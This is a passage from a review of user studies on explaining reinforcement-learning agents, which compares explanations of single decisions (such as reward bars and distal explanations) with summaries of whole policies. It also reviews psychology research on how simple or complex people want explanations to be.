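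When participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, their accuracy didn't differ significantly between written summaries and clips for any of the three agents. For an agent that could see only a small area around itself, people with the written summary were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the written summary because it told them why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had only records of observations, actions and rewards, so it inferred any reasons it gave from the agent's behaviour. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked summaries of six agents, and the average precision was 0.819, counting partial matches as half. All three who checked one summary rejected its claim that the agent frequently checked for walls. In future comparisons of scope, if one explanation is a text and the other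 a video, people may simply be choosing the text.

Summaries that help people answer more questions correctly don't always get higher ratings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the new summary improved participants' accuracy, but they rated it significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the older summary's flowchart layout more familiar. *INSIGHTS* (2026) found nearly the opposite when it applied summaries to programs that make predictions from time series, such as repeated measurements. Its 103 participants rated the new summaries as more complete and the task as less demanding, but the gain in accuracy was only marginally significant (0.77 against 0.68, p = 0.08).

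Of these newer studies, *xSRL* (2024) comes closest to making the missing comparison, because it tested local explanations, global explanations and both together. Participants answered questions about agents in a navigation task, such as what an agent would do in a risky state, why it chose an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Their answers were more accurate with global explanations than with local ones (60.37% vs. 48.14% in one set of results and 73.7% vs. 68.88% in the other).

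These figures favour explaining the whole policy, even though one of the questions asked for the reason behind a single action. But the question about reaching the goal concerned the whole run, which may have given global explanations an advantage. The local explanations also covered only the states with the highest estimated risk, so their results depended on which states were selected as well as on their scope. The figures measure correct answers, so they don't show which kind of explanation participants would have chosen.

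## The case for explaining single decisions

People often want an explanation because an agent has just done something they didn't expect, and a general description of the agent's behaviour may not cover that decision. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which people asked "why" when a system behaved unexpectedly.

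Explaining single decisions might also teach people about the policy. Anderson and colleagues adopt the view that someone who learns the reasons for enough individual decisions will come to understand how the agent behaves in general.

An agent's reasons can also reveal priorities that its behaviour does not show. The grid-world agent enters the forest to avoid the monster. Another agent that earned points for every forest square might take the same route, and clips of the two would look identical. Someone who knew their reasons could predict that only the second agent would still enter the forest if the monster were gone.

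### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition gives those reasons in numbers, with one part of the Q-value for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. The table splits the two Q-values from the earlier grid-world example, where "up" was worth 90 points and "right" 44.

| Type of reward | Up | Right | Up minus right |
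|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Forest | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Monster | 0 | −25 | +25 |
| Goal | +100 | +75 | +25 |
| **Total** | **90** | **44** | **+46** |

The figures for "right" are averages. The agent reaches the goal in three runs out of four, which gives 0.75 × 100 = 75, and the monster catches it in the other, which gives 0.25 × −100 = −25. The agent takes seven ordinary steps in a successful run and three in a failed one, so the steps subtract an average of 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6 points.

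The totals show only that the agent rates "up" 46 points higher. The parts show that the forest counts against going up, but the monster and the goal outweigh it. Researchers usually draw the parts as a bar chart for each action.

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to compare a pair of actions. A reward difference explanation lists the differences, as in the last column. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Going up has one disadvantage, worth 6 points, and the monster row alone outweighs it, so the explanation can be "The agent goes up because it is less likely to meet the monster." The goal row would also be enough. The two rows partly overlap, because a run that the monster ends never reaches the goal, but the numbers don't show this.

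The agent learns each part separately. After every move, it updates the part for reward type c as follows:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)].

R_c is the reward of that type the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the agent's next action, and α controls how quickly new experience replaces the old estimate. All the parts use the same next action. The monster part therefore estimates how much reward an agent will lose to the monster while also trying to reach the goal, rather than how much it would lose if it were only avoiding monsters.

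Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that the agent uses these numbers to choose its actions, whereas a saliency map is usually computed after training and may misrepresent what the agent learned. Splitting the reward didn't seem to make the agent worse, since agents with and without the split earned similar rewards in a check on a simulated highway.

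The method needs a reward that divides into parts people understand. Researchers normally define the parts by hand, but *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns each part separately. *TalkToAgent* can also split a Q-value by time to show when the agent expects each reward.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. In the game they built, an agent controls a tank and must attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its friends are damaged. The 2020 article analyses the same experiment in more detail.

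For each of 14 decisions, participants looked at the map, predicted what the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, reward bars or both, but only after making their prediction, so they couldn't get the answer from the explanation. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

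Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw none (p = 0.005). Overall, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the people who saw both explanations, so they don't establish that either kind would have been enough on its own.

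The most striking result for the reward bars was that only people who saw them noticed a flaw in the agent. During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random, including its own side, and its Q-values still included the expected loss from such accidents after the random attacks had stopped. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". It was hard to spot by watching the agent, which never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. Eight participants noticed the flaw, and most people who saw the bars missed it. About half of all participants had seen bars, so all eight would come from that half by chance less than 1% of the time. But the researchers coded the descriptions for 18 features and highlighted the four with the most interesting differences, which makes a chance finding more likely.

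Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Of the 15 people who noticed this, ten had seen the maps.

Participants who saw reward bars reported higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations had the most difficulty. At every decision, seeing both added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. This group ran out of time 17 times, against 10 times for the other three groups combined. They had up to four rows of saliency maps to study, while the group with maps alone had one, so the amount of material may have caused some of the difficulty.

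More explanation sometimes made predictions worse. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while another with both explanations tried to combine several rules and chose wrongly. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could improve accuracy only a little.

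The bars were more useful when they showed the reason for a surprising choice. Many participants expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that threatened a friendly city, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of its six reward types concerned tanks, and the two groups with bars made the best predictions in all three situations that involved a tank. But at another surprising decision, everyone who had only the bars predicted wrongly, possibly because they overlooked how much weight the agent gave its own health.

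The researchers found no sign that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. This counts somewhat against the claim that explanations of single decisions gradually teach people the agent's policy, although the decisions varied so much in difficulty that a gradual improvement would have been hard to see. Anderson and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand, so that people can ask about the decisions that puzzle them and skip the rest. None of the groups saw an explanation of the policy, so the experiment can't show whether that would work better than explaining single decisions.

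### Reward bars compared with policy summaries

Septon and colleagues compared reward bars with a policy summary in two studies, one with a simulated car on a highway and the other with Pac-Man. They trained four cars that received different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane, and three Pac-Man agents with different priorities among normal pills, power pills and edible blue ghosts. They recruited 164 people for each study and, after screening, analysed data from 127 in the highway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study.

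The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups:

| | Ordinary states, sampled at random | States selected by HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reward bars** | Short videos | Short videos |
| **With reward bars** | Still images with bars | Still images with bars |

Every participant saw eight states for each car or five states for each Pac-Man agent. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and lane changes, they said which one the agent prioritised or that it had no preference.

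People who saw reward bars for ordinary states identified the agent's priorities better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, both in Highway (p = 0.017) and in Pac-Man (p < 0.001). The bars therefore more than made up for a less careful choice of states. People with bars also did better than people with videos when both groups saw the same states, whether those were ordinary (p = 0.014 in Highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man) or selected by HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.018 and p < 0.001).

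HIGHLIGHTS videos were better than videos of ordinary states only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Across all the agents, adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS states wasn't significantly better than adding them to ordinary states. Any benefit from the combination appeared only when an agent's priorities were close together. The table gives the average share of correct answers for two such agents.

| What participants saw | "Fast and Furious" car | "Blue Ghost" Pac-Man |
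|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary states with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary videos | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the people who watched videos of this car did no better than chance. The combination scored highest, but its 95% confidence interval (0.41 to 0.69) overlaps the interval for bars on ordinary states (0.34 to 0.54), and the researchers report no significance test for this agent. For the Pac-Man agent, HIGHLIGHTS videos did almost as well as the combination, so the choice of states seems to explain most of the gain.

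Groups that performed better weren't necessarily more satisfied. In Highway, the groups' satisfaction ratings didn't differ. In Pac-Man, the three groups shown bars, HIGHLIGHTS videos or both gave average ratings of 5.34 to 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 from the group shown ordinary videos. People with bars performed much better than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos but were about equally satisfied.

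### Did the test favour reward bars?

The participants had to say which reward an agent prioritised, and the bars showed the value of each reward. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition "may have been too suited for our experimental task". An advantage on this task doesn't show that the bars would help people predict what an agent will do in a new state. The earlier experiment tested predictions, and the bars helped at some decisions but not others.

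The problem is worse in the Pac-Man study. A maze contains far more normal pills than power pills, so an agent may spend most of its time on normal pills even though each is worth the least. The researchers therefore couldn't infer an agent's priorities from its reward settings alone. They set the correct answers by observing each agent's actions and Q-values over several games. The bars showed Q-values from the same agents, so participants who saw them had some of the same kind of evidence that the researchers had used to write the answer key. The Highway results are more convincing, even though their p-values are larger, because the correct answers followed from the reward settings.

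Participants also saw several explained decisions, so every group saw something of the agent's general behaviour, as in the earlier studies of policy summaries. The study therefore supports explaining a set of decisions when people need to learn an agent's priorities. It provides less evidence on whether a single chart helps a passenger who asks why the car has just changed lanes.

The two kinds of explanation also differed in format, because the groups with bars saw still images and the others saw videos. Septon and colleagues chose still images because people in the earlier study by Huber's team had struggled to follow saliency maps in video. The groups with bars did better even though still images, unlike videos, don't show what the agent did before and after a decision. But still images may be easier to study, and a group that saw them without bars would have shown how much that mattered.

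### Adding the outcome of the alternative

Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain from an action but not what would happen on the road. Amitai and colleagues tested whether people learn more from seeing both. Their method, COViz, compares seven-step clips of a car's best and second-best actions. To produce the second clip, COViz forces the car to take the second-best action once, then lets it follow its usual policy.

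This creates a difficulty, because the car can often correct the change at once, and the two paths then look nearly the same. The researchers found that the Q-value gaps used by HIGHLIGHTS tended to select exactly such moments. They instead compared the values of the two states the car would reach at the end of the clip:

importance = |V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path)|.

V is the total reward the agent expects from a state onwards. Participants saw the four highest-scoring moments for each of three cars and judged which rewards each car prioritised. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw only one kind of explanation, while each of the 49 people in the second used all three kinds of local explanation.

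| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without a local explanation | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining COViz with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies (p < 0.001), while the two methods didn't differ significantly. In the first study, the combination helped most with a car whose two highest rewards, for changing lanes and for driving in the right-hand lane, tended to come together, so it was hard to tell from behaviour alone which of the two the car was pursuing.

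Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for COViz and for reward bars as better than random. That is true if participants had a third option, that the car had no preference, as in the study by Septon and colleagues, because guessing would then score 0.33. If they had to choose between two rewards, guessing would score 0.50, and only the combination of the two methods would beat it. In either case, combining the methods clearly improved the scores.

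Many participants nevertheless disliked the combination. In the second study, 26 of the 49 ranked it last and 28 ranked COViz first. One called the combination "too confusing", and the researchers suspect it overloaded people. Participants always saw the combination last, so tiredness may have lowered its ranking. In the first study, the group without a local explanation had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7), but the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

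### Inferring a goal from local explanations

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people can work out an agent's general goal from explanations that each start from a single state. Their method, SSX, works in three steps:

1. Collect the states that the agent could reach within a fixed number of moves.
2. Group together states that the policy is likely to move between.
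3. In each group, find the "strategic states", which lie on many of the likely paths out of the group.

In a building with four rooms, the groups roughly match the rooms and the strategic states are the doorways. The explanation shows some states from a group together with the strategic state the agent is heading for.

The participants had to tell apart two agents in a small version of Pac-Man, one trained to eat all the food and the other to hunt the ghost. They saw ten SSX explanations and ten drawings of rules from a decision tree that imitated an agent's whole policy. For each, they answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". The researchers received 37 responses and removed five that looked like duplicates.

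Participants identified the goal significantly more often with SSX (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" for fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations and more than 25% of the decision-tree drawings. They also rated SSX as more complete, sufficient, satisfying and easy to understand.

Here a local method beat a global one at a question about the agent's overall goal. But SSX describes where the agent is heading over the next several moves, so its scope is closer to a path than to a single action. The format differed too, since SSX displayed actual game boards while the decision tree highlighted regions where its rules applied. Luss and colleagues designed both drawings, and a different one for the tree might have been clearer.

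Newer results on the same kind of task are less encouraging. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants matched explanations to an agent's goal, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. With SARFA, a method that produces saliency maps, they were right only 22.5% of the time. With a method that shows the agent's expected future rewards, they did little better than chance on three goals but were right 50.5% of the time for an agent trained to lose a life and 46.5% for one trained to survive. Knowing what rewards an agent expects may help only when people can easily see which goal would produce them.

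*CausalXRL* (2026) is one of the few papers that compare people's opinions of local and global explanations. It explains agents with cause-and-effect diagrams, either for a particular situation or for the agents' overall behaviour. Participants rated the local diagrams slightly higher for understanding (4.63 against 4.50) and higher by a wider margin for satisfaction (4.50 against 4.00) and sufficient information (4.38 against 3.75). These averages are all multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimal places, so there may have been only eight participants. The global diagram also didn't show how strongly each cause influenced its effects, which the researchers say made it harder to understand.

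## The case for explaining an action by where it leads

Reward bars include the later rewards an agent expects, but only as totals. A long bar for "monster" doesn't show where the monster is or what the agent will do to avoid it. Some researchers therefore want explanations that still explain a single action but also describe what that action leads to, such as a later action, an intermediate goal or something the user values.

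In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) give the example of a household robot asked to wash a shirt. The robot takes the unwashed shirt out of the washing machine. If the owner asks why, "Because the shirt was in the washing machine" is true but unhelpful. The owner needs to know that the robot is going to soak the shirt in warm water first to make the dirt easier to remove.

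### Explanations that people write themselves

One argument for this view is that people mention later actions when they explain an agent to someone else. The evidence comes from *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which 30 people watched an agent play StarCraft II, a strategy game where players construct buildings and train soldiers to attack an opponent. Ten people only watched the agent, ten also read explanations based on its current state and action, and ten read explanations based on cause and effect. In each of eight further rounds, the participants watched new play, predicted the agent's next action and wrote their own explanation of its behaviour, producing 240 explanations in total.

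The researchers divided the explanations into short pieces and labelled the idea in each. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of buildings. References to future actions came third. One participant, for example, wrote that the agent would want a barracks so that it could train soldiers.

In the paper's introduction, the researchers write that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action, but third place doesn't support so strong a claim. The task may also have encouraged participants to mention the future, because they wrote each explanation alongside a prediction of what the agent would do next. For example, "The army is in good health. it will most likely continue to attack" is as much a forecast as an explanation. People who write about the future in their own explanations don't necessarily want a machine to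 do the same, although it's reasonable to guess that they do.

### Opportunity chains

Psychologists call a series of events an opportunity chain if A enables B and B causes C. A storm leaves water on a road, the water makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In StarCraft II, a barracks enables the agent to train marines, and it can then attack with them. The 2020 paper calls the later action the distal action. To explain why an agent does something, the researchers' program combines three models:

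1. The researchers draw a causal graph by hand. It shows which actions change which quantities. For instance, training marines increases the number of allied units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.
2. A decision tree learns to imitate the agent from records of its play. The branch that ends in the agent's action contains the quantities that led to the choice.
3. The program keeps only those quantities that also lie on the action's causal chain.
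4. A recurrent neural network, a model that processes sequences, predicts the distal action. The program includes this action only if it lies on the same causal chain.
5. A template turns the result into a sentence.

For a "why not" question, the program also changes the state slightly until the tree chooses the other action, and reports which quantity changed the choice. In one of the paper's examples, the agent trains a marine instead of building a barracks because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units. Training the marine enables an attack, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

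The decision tree only approximates the agent. Across six test problems, it correctly predicted between 68% and 97% of the agent's actions, and it was most accurate in StarCraft II. When it predicts the wrong action, the explanation may give a reason that had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

The researchers then compared distal explanations with causal ones and with no explanation. Each of 90 participants saw all three conditions, each in a different scenario, and answered four prediction questions per scenario. In two scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they had to help the agent build a series of structures, and they said what they themselves would do next.

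| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

People did significantly better with distal explanations than with none in every scenario. They did significantly better with distal than with causal explanations only when they worked with the agent (p < 0.001). In the joint task, about 40% of people gave distal explanations the top mark for being complete, sufficient, satisfying and understandable, compared with about 20% for causal ones. In the rescue, causal explanations received slightly more top marks on three of the four ratings, but none of the differences was significant.

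The researchers don't know why the advantage was so much larger in the joint task. A likely reason is that a partner has to prepare for what the agent will do later. A partner who learns that the agent is building one structure to make another possible can work out how to help. That information is less useful to an onlooker who has to guess the agent's next action.

The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of a longer horizon, because the causal explanations already mentioned the agent's final goal. The distal explanations added an intermediate step and, in the marine example, the target of 18 units. In that example, they were also longer, at 37 words compared with 28. The result supports naming the intermediate step when people work with an agent, but some of the benefit may have come from the other added information.

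### One key point or all of them

Drawing a causal graph by hand becomes impractical in a large environment. Sakai and colleagues instead find the states on a route that are hard to bypass. Their program starts from a state on the agent's best route, makes several random moves in a simulation, and then lets the agent continue to its goal. If the agent usually comes back through the same state, that state is hard to bypass. The agent would return more often through a doorway between two rooms than through a square in the middle of an open floor.

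In the test grid, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The program selected exactly these three points from a route of about 20 steps. It then simulated the route the user expected and kept only the points that this route would miss, called key points. If the user was wrong about where the door was, the key points were passing through the door and reaching the goal. The shortest explanation gave only the first key point.

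Sixty people rated the explanations in two experiments. In the first, they saw the agent's starting position and then either every step of its route, the selected points, or randomly chosen steps. They rated the selected points higher than random steps on succinctness, on whether they could predict the route, and overall. They also found the selected points more succinct than the full route. However, overall ratings correlated strongly with feeling able to predict the route (0.74) and hardly at all with succinctness (0.08). Succinctness made a difference only among people who felt able to predict the route. In that group, those who found the explanation succinct gave it an average of 4.07 out of 5 overall, and the others gave it 3.23.

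In the second experiment, participants watched what the agent had done so far, read what it would do next, and saw either all the key points or only the first. Ratings of the two versions differed significantly only for succinctness. Overall ratings varied more for the single-point version (variance 1.45) than for the longer one (0.93). Sakai and colleagues conclude that some people were content to know that the agent needed the key, while others wanted to know what would happen after that.

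Ratings for understanding were above 4 in the second experiment but only 3.38 for the selected points in the first. The questions were different, so the higher ratings don't show that the second set of explanations was better. A few points can be enough to explain why an agent turns left, because a person may only need to know that the key is on the left. To predict the agent's route, they need to know every turn, and three points on a 20-step route leave most of the turns out.

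The participants also knew beforehand that the agent had to get the key and then go through the door. The explanation mostly told them where the key and door were, so the reason for an action was easier to grasp than it would be with an unfamiliar robot. The ratings measure whether people thought they understood, but no one tested whether they could predict where the agent would go.

### Naming the danger on the other route

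Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, did check predictions. When a user expected a different action, their method describes what lies along each route. If the user expected a robot to go up, the explanation might be that going up passes close to some stairs and the other route is safer.

To produce such an explanation, the researchers train an extra model for each source of reward c, such as the goal or the stairs, while the agent is learning. The model estimates how strongly that source affects a state:

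U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′).

Here r_c is the reward from source c and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value turns a penalty into a measure of strength, so a high value near the stairs means the stairs matter there. The maximum makes this different from reward decomposition, in which each part is calculated as if the agent will follow its own policy. Each of these models instead estimates what would happen if the agent headed straight for that one source, so the values don't add up to the agent's Q-value. When the researchers added the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones and chose the highest-scoring action, the result matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time at places where at least one influence was strong.

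The program simulates the agent's route and the user's alternative, averages each influence over each route, and turns any clear difference into a sentence.

In the user study, 81 people watched an agent cross a room containing coloured shapes, some of which were dangerous. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone's prediction was wrong. Participants then saw one of three explanations or none, and predicted whether the agent would go up or down in the next two rounds. One group read which coloured objects influenced each route, another saw a heat map of the agent's expected reward at every position, and a third saw the average Q-value of each route, such as 9.84 against 9.66.

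| What participants saw | Both predictions correct | Rating for understandability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 86% | 4.38 |
| Average Q-values | 67% | 3.28 |
| Heat map | 63% | 3.00 |
| No explanation | 55% | not reported |

The only significant difference in predictions was between the experiential explanation and no explanation. The groups had about 20 people each, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of the experiential explanation over the other two explanations. People rated the experiential explanations significantly easier to understand than either alternative, and more complete and satisfying than the heat map. The experiential explanations also had the highest average rating on every question except the one about trust.

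All three explanations took later rewards into account, but only the experiential explanations named what the agent was avoiding. Of the people who read them, 71% used the same kinds of information in their own reasoning, compared with 28% of those who saw Q-values and 21% of those who saw the heat map. Taking later rewards into account seems to be of little use to people if the explanation reduces those rewards to a number.

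### Beliefs, goals and values

Programmers give a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent its reasons in advance, as a tree in which each goal branches into smaller goals and finally into actions. A program can explain an action by citing the goal above it, the belief that made it possible, or the step that comes after it. For agents that learn from rewards, researchers have to reconstruct the reasons after the fact.

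*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, 2010) compared these three kinds of reason in an experiment. A pancake-making agent might break an egg to make batter (goal), because it has an egg (belief), or so that it can stir the mixture (next step). Thirty people, ten for each kind of reason, rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. Goals received slightly higher ratings on average, but with such small groups this difference isn't very reliable, and for some actions the next step did better. When participants put together their own explanations from parts of the tree, every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. The main finding was the variation between actions, which suggests that no single kind of reason suits everything an agent does.

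In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) added values, the reasons for preferring one option to another, to the explanations. Their survey of at least 74 people described a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who normally walks or cycles home. Participants ranked five explanations that combined different elements. The table shows how including each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation.

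| Element | Example | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The bus is faster than walking, and speed matters most to you. | 11 times as high |
| Belief | There was no bicycle, and there was money for the bus. | 2.3 times as high |
| Goal | The assistant wanted you to be able to catch the bus. | 1.7 times as high |
| Link | You needed a ticket in order to take the bus. | 0.3 times as high |

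People most liked explanations that combined beliefs and values. The researchers concluded that explanations with a single element, which earlier studies had often used, are too short. But explanations with only values ranked level with those that had all four elements and above those that combined beliefs and goals, so the kind of reason mattered at least as much as the number.

The result for links poses a problem for explaining actions through opportunity chains, because both describe how one step makes another possible. However, only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko don't recommend leaving links out on this evidence, although they note that Harbers and colleagues also found in 2010 that people hardly ever chose them.

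The two sets of results may be compatible. Everyone knows that passengers need tickets, so participants learned nothing from the link. They were surprised by the choice of the bus, which the value explained. In the joint StarCraft task, few people would have known which structures made which others possible, so the link was useful. An explanation of where an action leads has to include something the person doesn't already know.

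Asking "why this rather than that?" can shorten an explanation and remove the goal from it. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff describes an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six elements, including the goal. If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that to borrowing one. This shorter explanation leaves out the goal because both actions serve it.

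Contrastive explanations work if the user has the alternative in mind. In one of the study's scenarios, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they had never expected the robot to toss it. These preferences came from direct comparisons. When separate groups each rated the quality of one kind of explanation, their ratings didn't differ significantly in any of the six scenarios, so people may not notice what an explanation lacks until they see the other one.

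### A longer horizon or a wider scope?

Researchers who explain actions by their consequences ask how far ahead an explanation should look, which is partly a different question from how much behaviour it should cover. They leave the second question open. Van der Waa and colleagues asked about distant consequences separately in 2018, but didn't report a preference for them.

It is hard to make an explanation look further ahead without also covering more of the agent's actions. "The agent is training marines in order to attack" describes two actions. A list of all the key points outlines the agent's path, and the experiential explanations in the user study averaged influences over two entire routes. An explanation can stay narrower by mentioning only the outcome, such as reaching the goal without meeting the monster in the grid world. But this would have been less useful in the joint StarCraft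 task, where people needed to know what the agent would do on the way there.

Some reasons for a single action also describe part of the policy. A user who learns that the phone assistant puts speed first can guess what it will do when it rains or when the bicycle is back. A reason like "to get the key" helps a user guess what an agent will do only where there is a key.

None of these studies offered participants a description of the agent's whole policy as an alternative. They give good reason to include a purpose or a consequence when someone asks about one action, but they can't show whether people who chose policy explanations in 2018 would have been just as happy with an explanation of a single action that included where the action would lead.

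## Does scope matter, or the amount of information?

Participants in the 2018 survey said they liked both ample information and explanations of strategy. Explanations of a policy usually give more information, so a preference for detail could account for both answers. This is more plausible if people like detail in general, but psychologists have found conflicting results on whether they do.

### Simple and complex explanations in psychology

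Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes, and found that people judged simpler explanations to be better and more likely to be true. In a typical problem, an alien has two symptoms. One disease could cause both, or two diseases could each cause one. According to Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, participants favoured the single disease unless the two diseases were at least ten times more probable.

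Zemla and colleagues found the opposite in 2017 with questions about the real world. When asked why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy, for example, people preferred an answer that combined several causes, such as exemptions for rural families and longer lives, to one that gave only some of them.

Lim and Oppenheimer tried to reconcile the two results by proposing that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains, and that the aliens in Lombrozo's study were simpler than the questions in Zemla's. In one of their experiments, 286 people read short stories, such as one about a university having a great year, which gave either one or three examples of its success. Participants thought a satisfying explanation would need a complexity of 4.95 for the simple stories and 5.59 for the complex ones, on a nine-point scale. The gap was about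 the same in another experiment, where every story had two details but some mixed good news with bad, so the length of the story can't be the whole reason.

Another 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. For each extra point of complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points if the event was complex and by 0.24 if it was simple. People therefore liked more complex explanations even of simple events, which is evidence against the claim that they prefer simple explanations of such events. Among the explanations that people had written, complexity ratings correlated much more strongly with the number of words (0.87) than with the number of causes (0.45).

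If complexity matching applies to agents, the length people expect of an explanation may depend on its scope. A route is more complex than a step, so people may expect a longer explanation of it. Forty words might seem reasonable for an agent's route but excessive for one obvious move.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on the causal structure of the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults on three causal structures. Participants strongly preferred the simpler explanation when choosing between one cause and two causes of two independent effects. The preference was modest when either one cause or two together could produce a single effect. With the third structure, participants preferred the more complex explanation.

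Bechlivanidis and colleagues studied how concrete an explanation is, rather than how many causes it gives. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Process of Explanations*, people often preferred concrete explanations to abstract ones, as long as the concrete ones made clear what had caused the event. Participants didn't rate explanations lower for including facts unrelated to the event.

### Adding detail to a machine's explanation

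Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested how much detail people want from a machine. They worked with Consensus, a system that uses logical rules to detect events such as illegal fishing. Consensus records every step of its reasoning, which makes the full record tedious to read. The researchers' program can shorten it in three ways:

1. It removes repeated statements and purely logical steps, such as combining two facts into "both of these are true".
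2. It removes the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, such as the conditions that tend to produce a blizzard.
3. It removes background facts, such as 35 degrees being hotter than 25.

The researchers recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six conclusions about the weather or ships at sea, each with a shorter and a longer explanation side by side. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it was understandable, sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. The researchers compared nine pairs of detail levels. The longer explanation scored significantly higher on all five questions in five pairs, and on four of them in a sixth pair.

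The type of detail made a large difference. The table gives the average ratings of the shorter explanation and then the longer one.

| What the longer explanation added | Satisfying | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rules, with no background facts in either | 4.90 → 6.23 | 4.51 → 6.15 |
| Connecting rules, with background facts in both | 5.09 → 5.74 | 5.12 → 5.94 |
| Background facts, with no connecting rules in either | 5.05 → 5.83 | 4.78 → 5.75 |
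| Background facts, with connecting rules in both | 5.77 → 5.71 | 5.80 → 6.09 |
| Repeated statements and logical steps | 5.57 → 5.14 | 5.35 → 5.89 |

Connecting rules raised the ratings whether or not the explanations included background facts. Background facts helped only when the rules were missing, but this may be due to the scenarios used, since each comparison had only two. One of the added facts was that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, which participants dismissed as common sense. About 75% of people who saw this comparison said the longer explanation added nothing helpful. Blom and colleagues were surprised that people objected to obvious facts when Bechlivanidis's participants had tolerated irrelevant ones, and they left the reason to future research.

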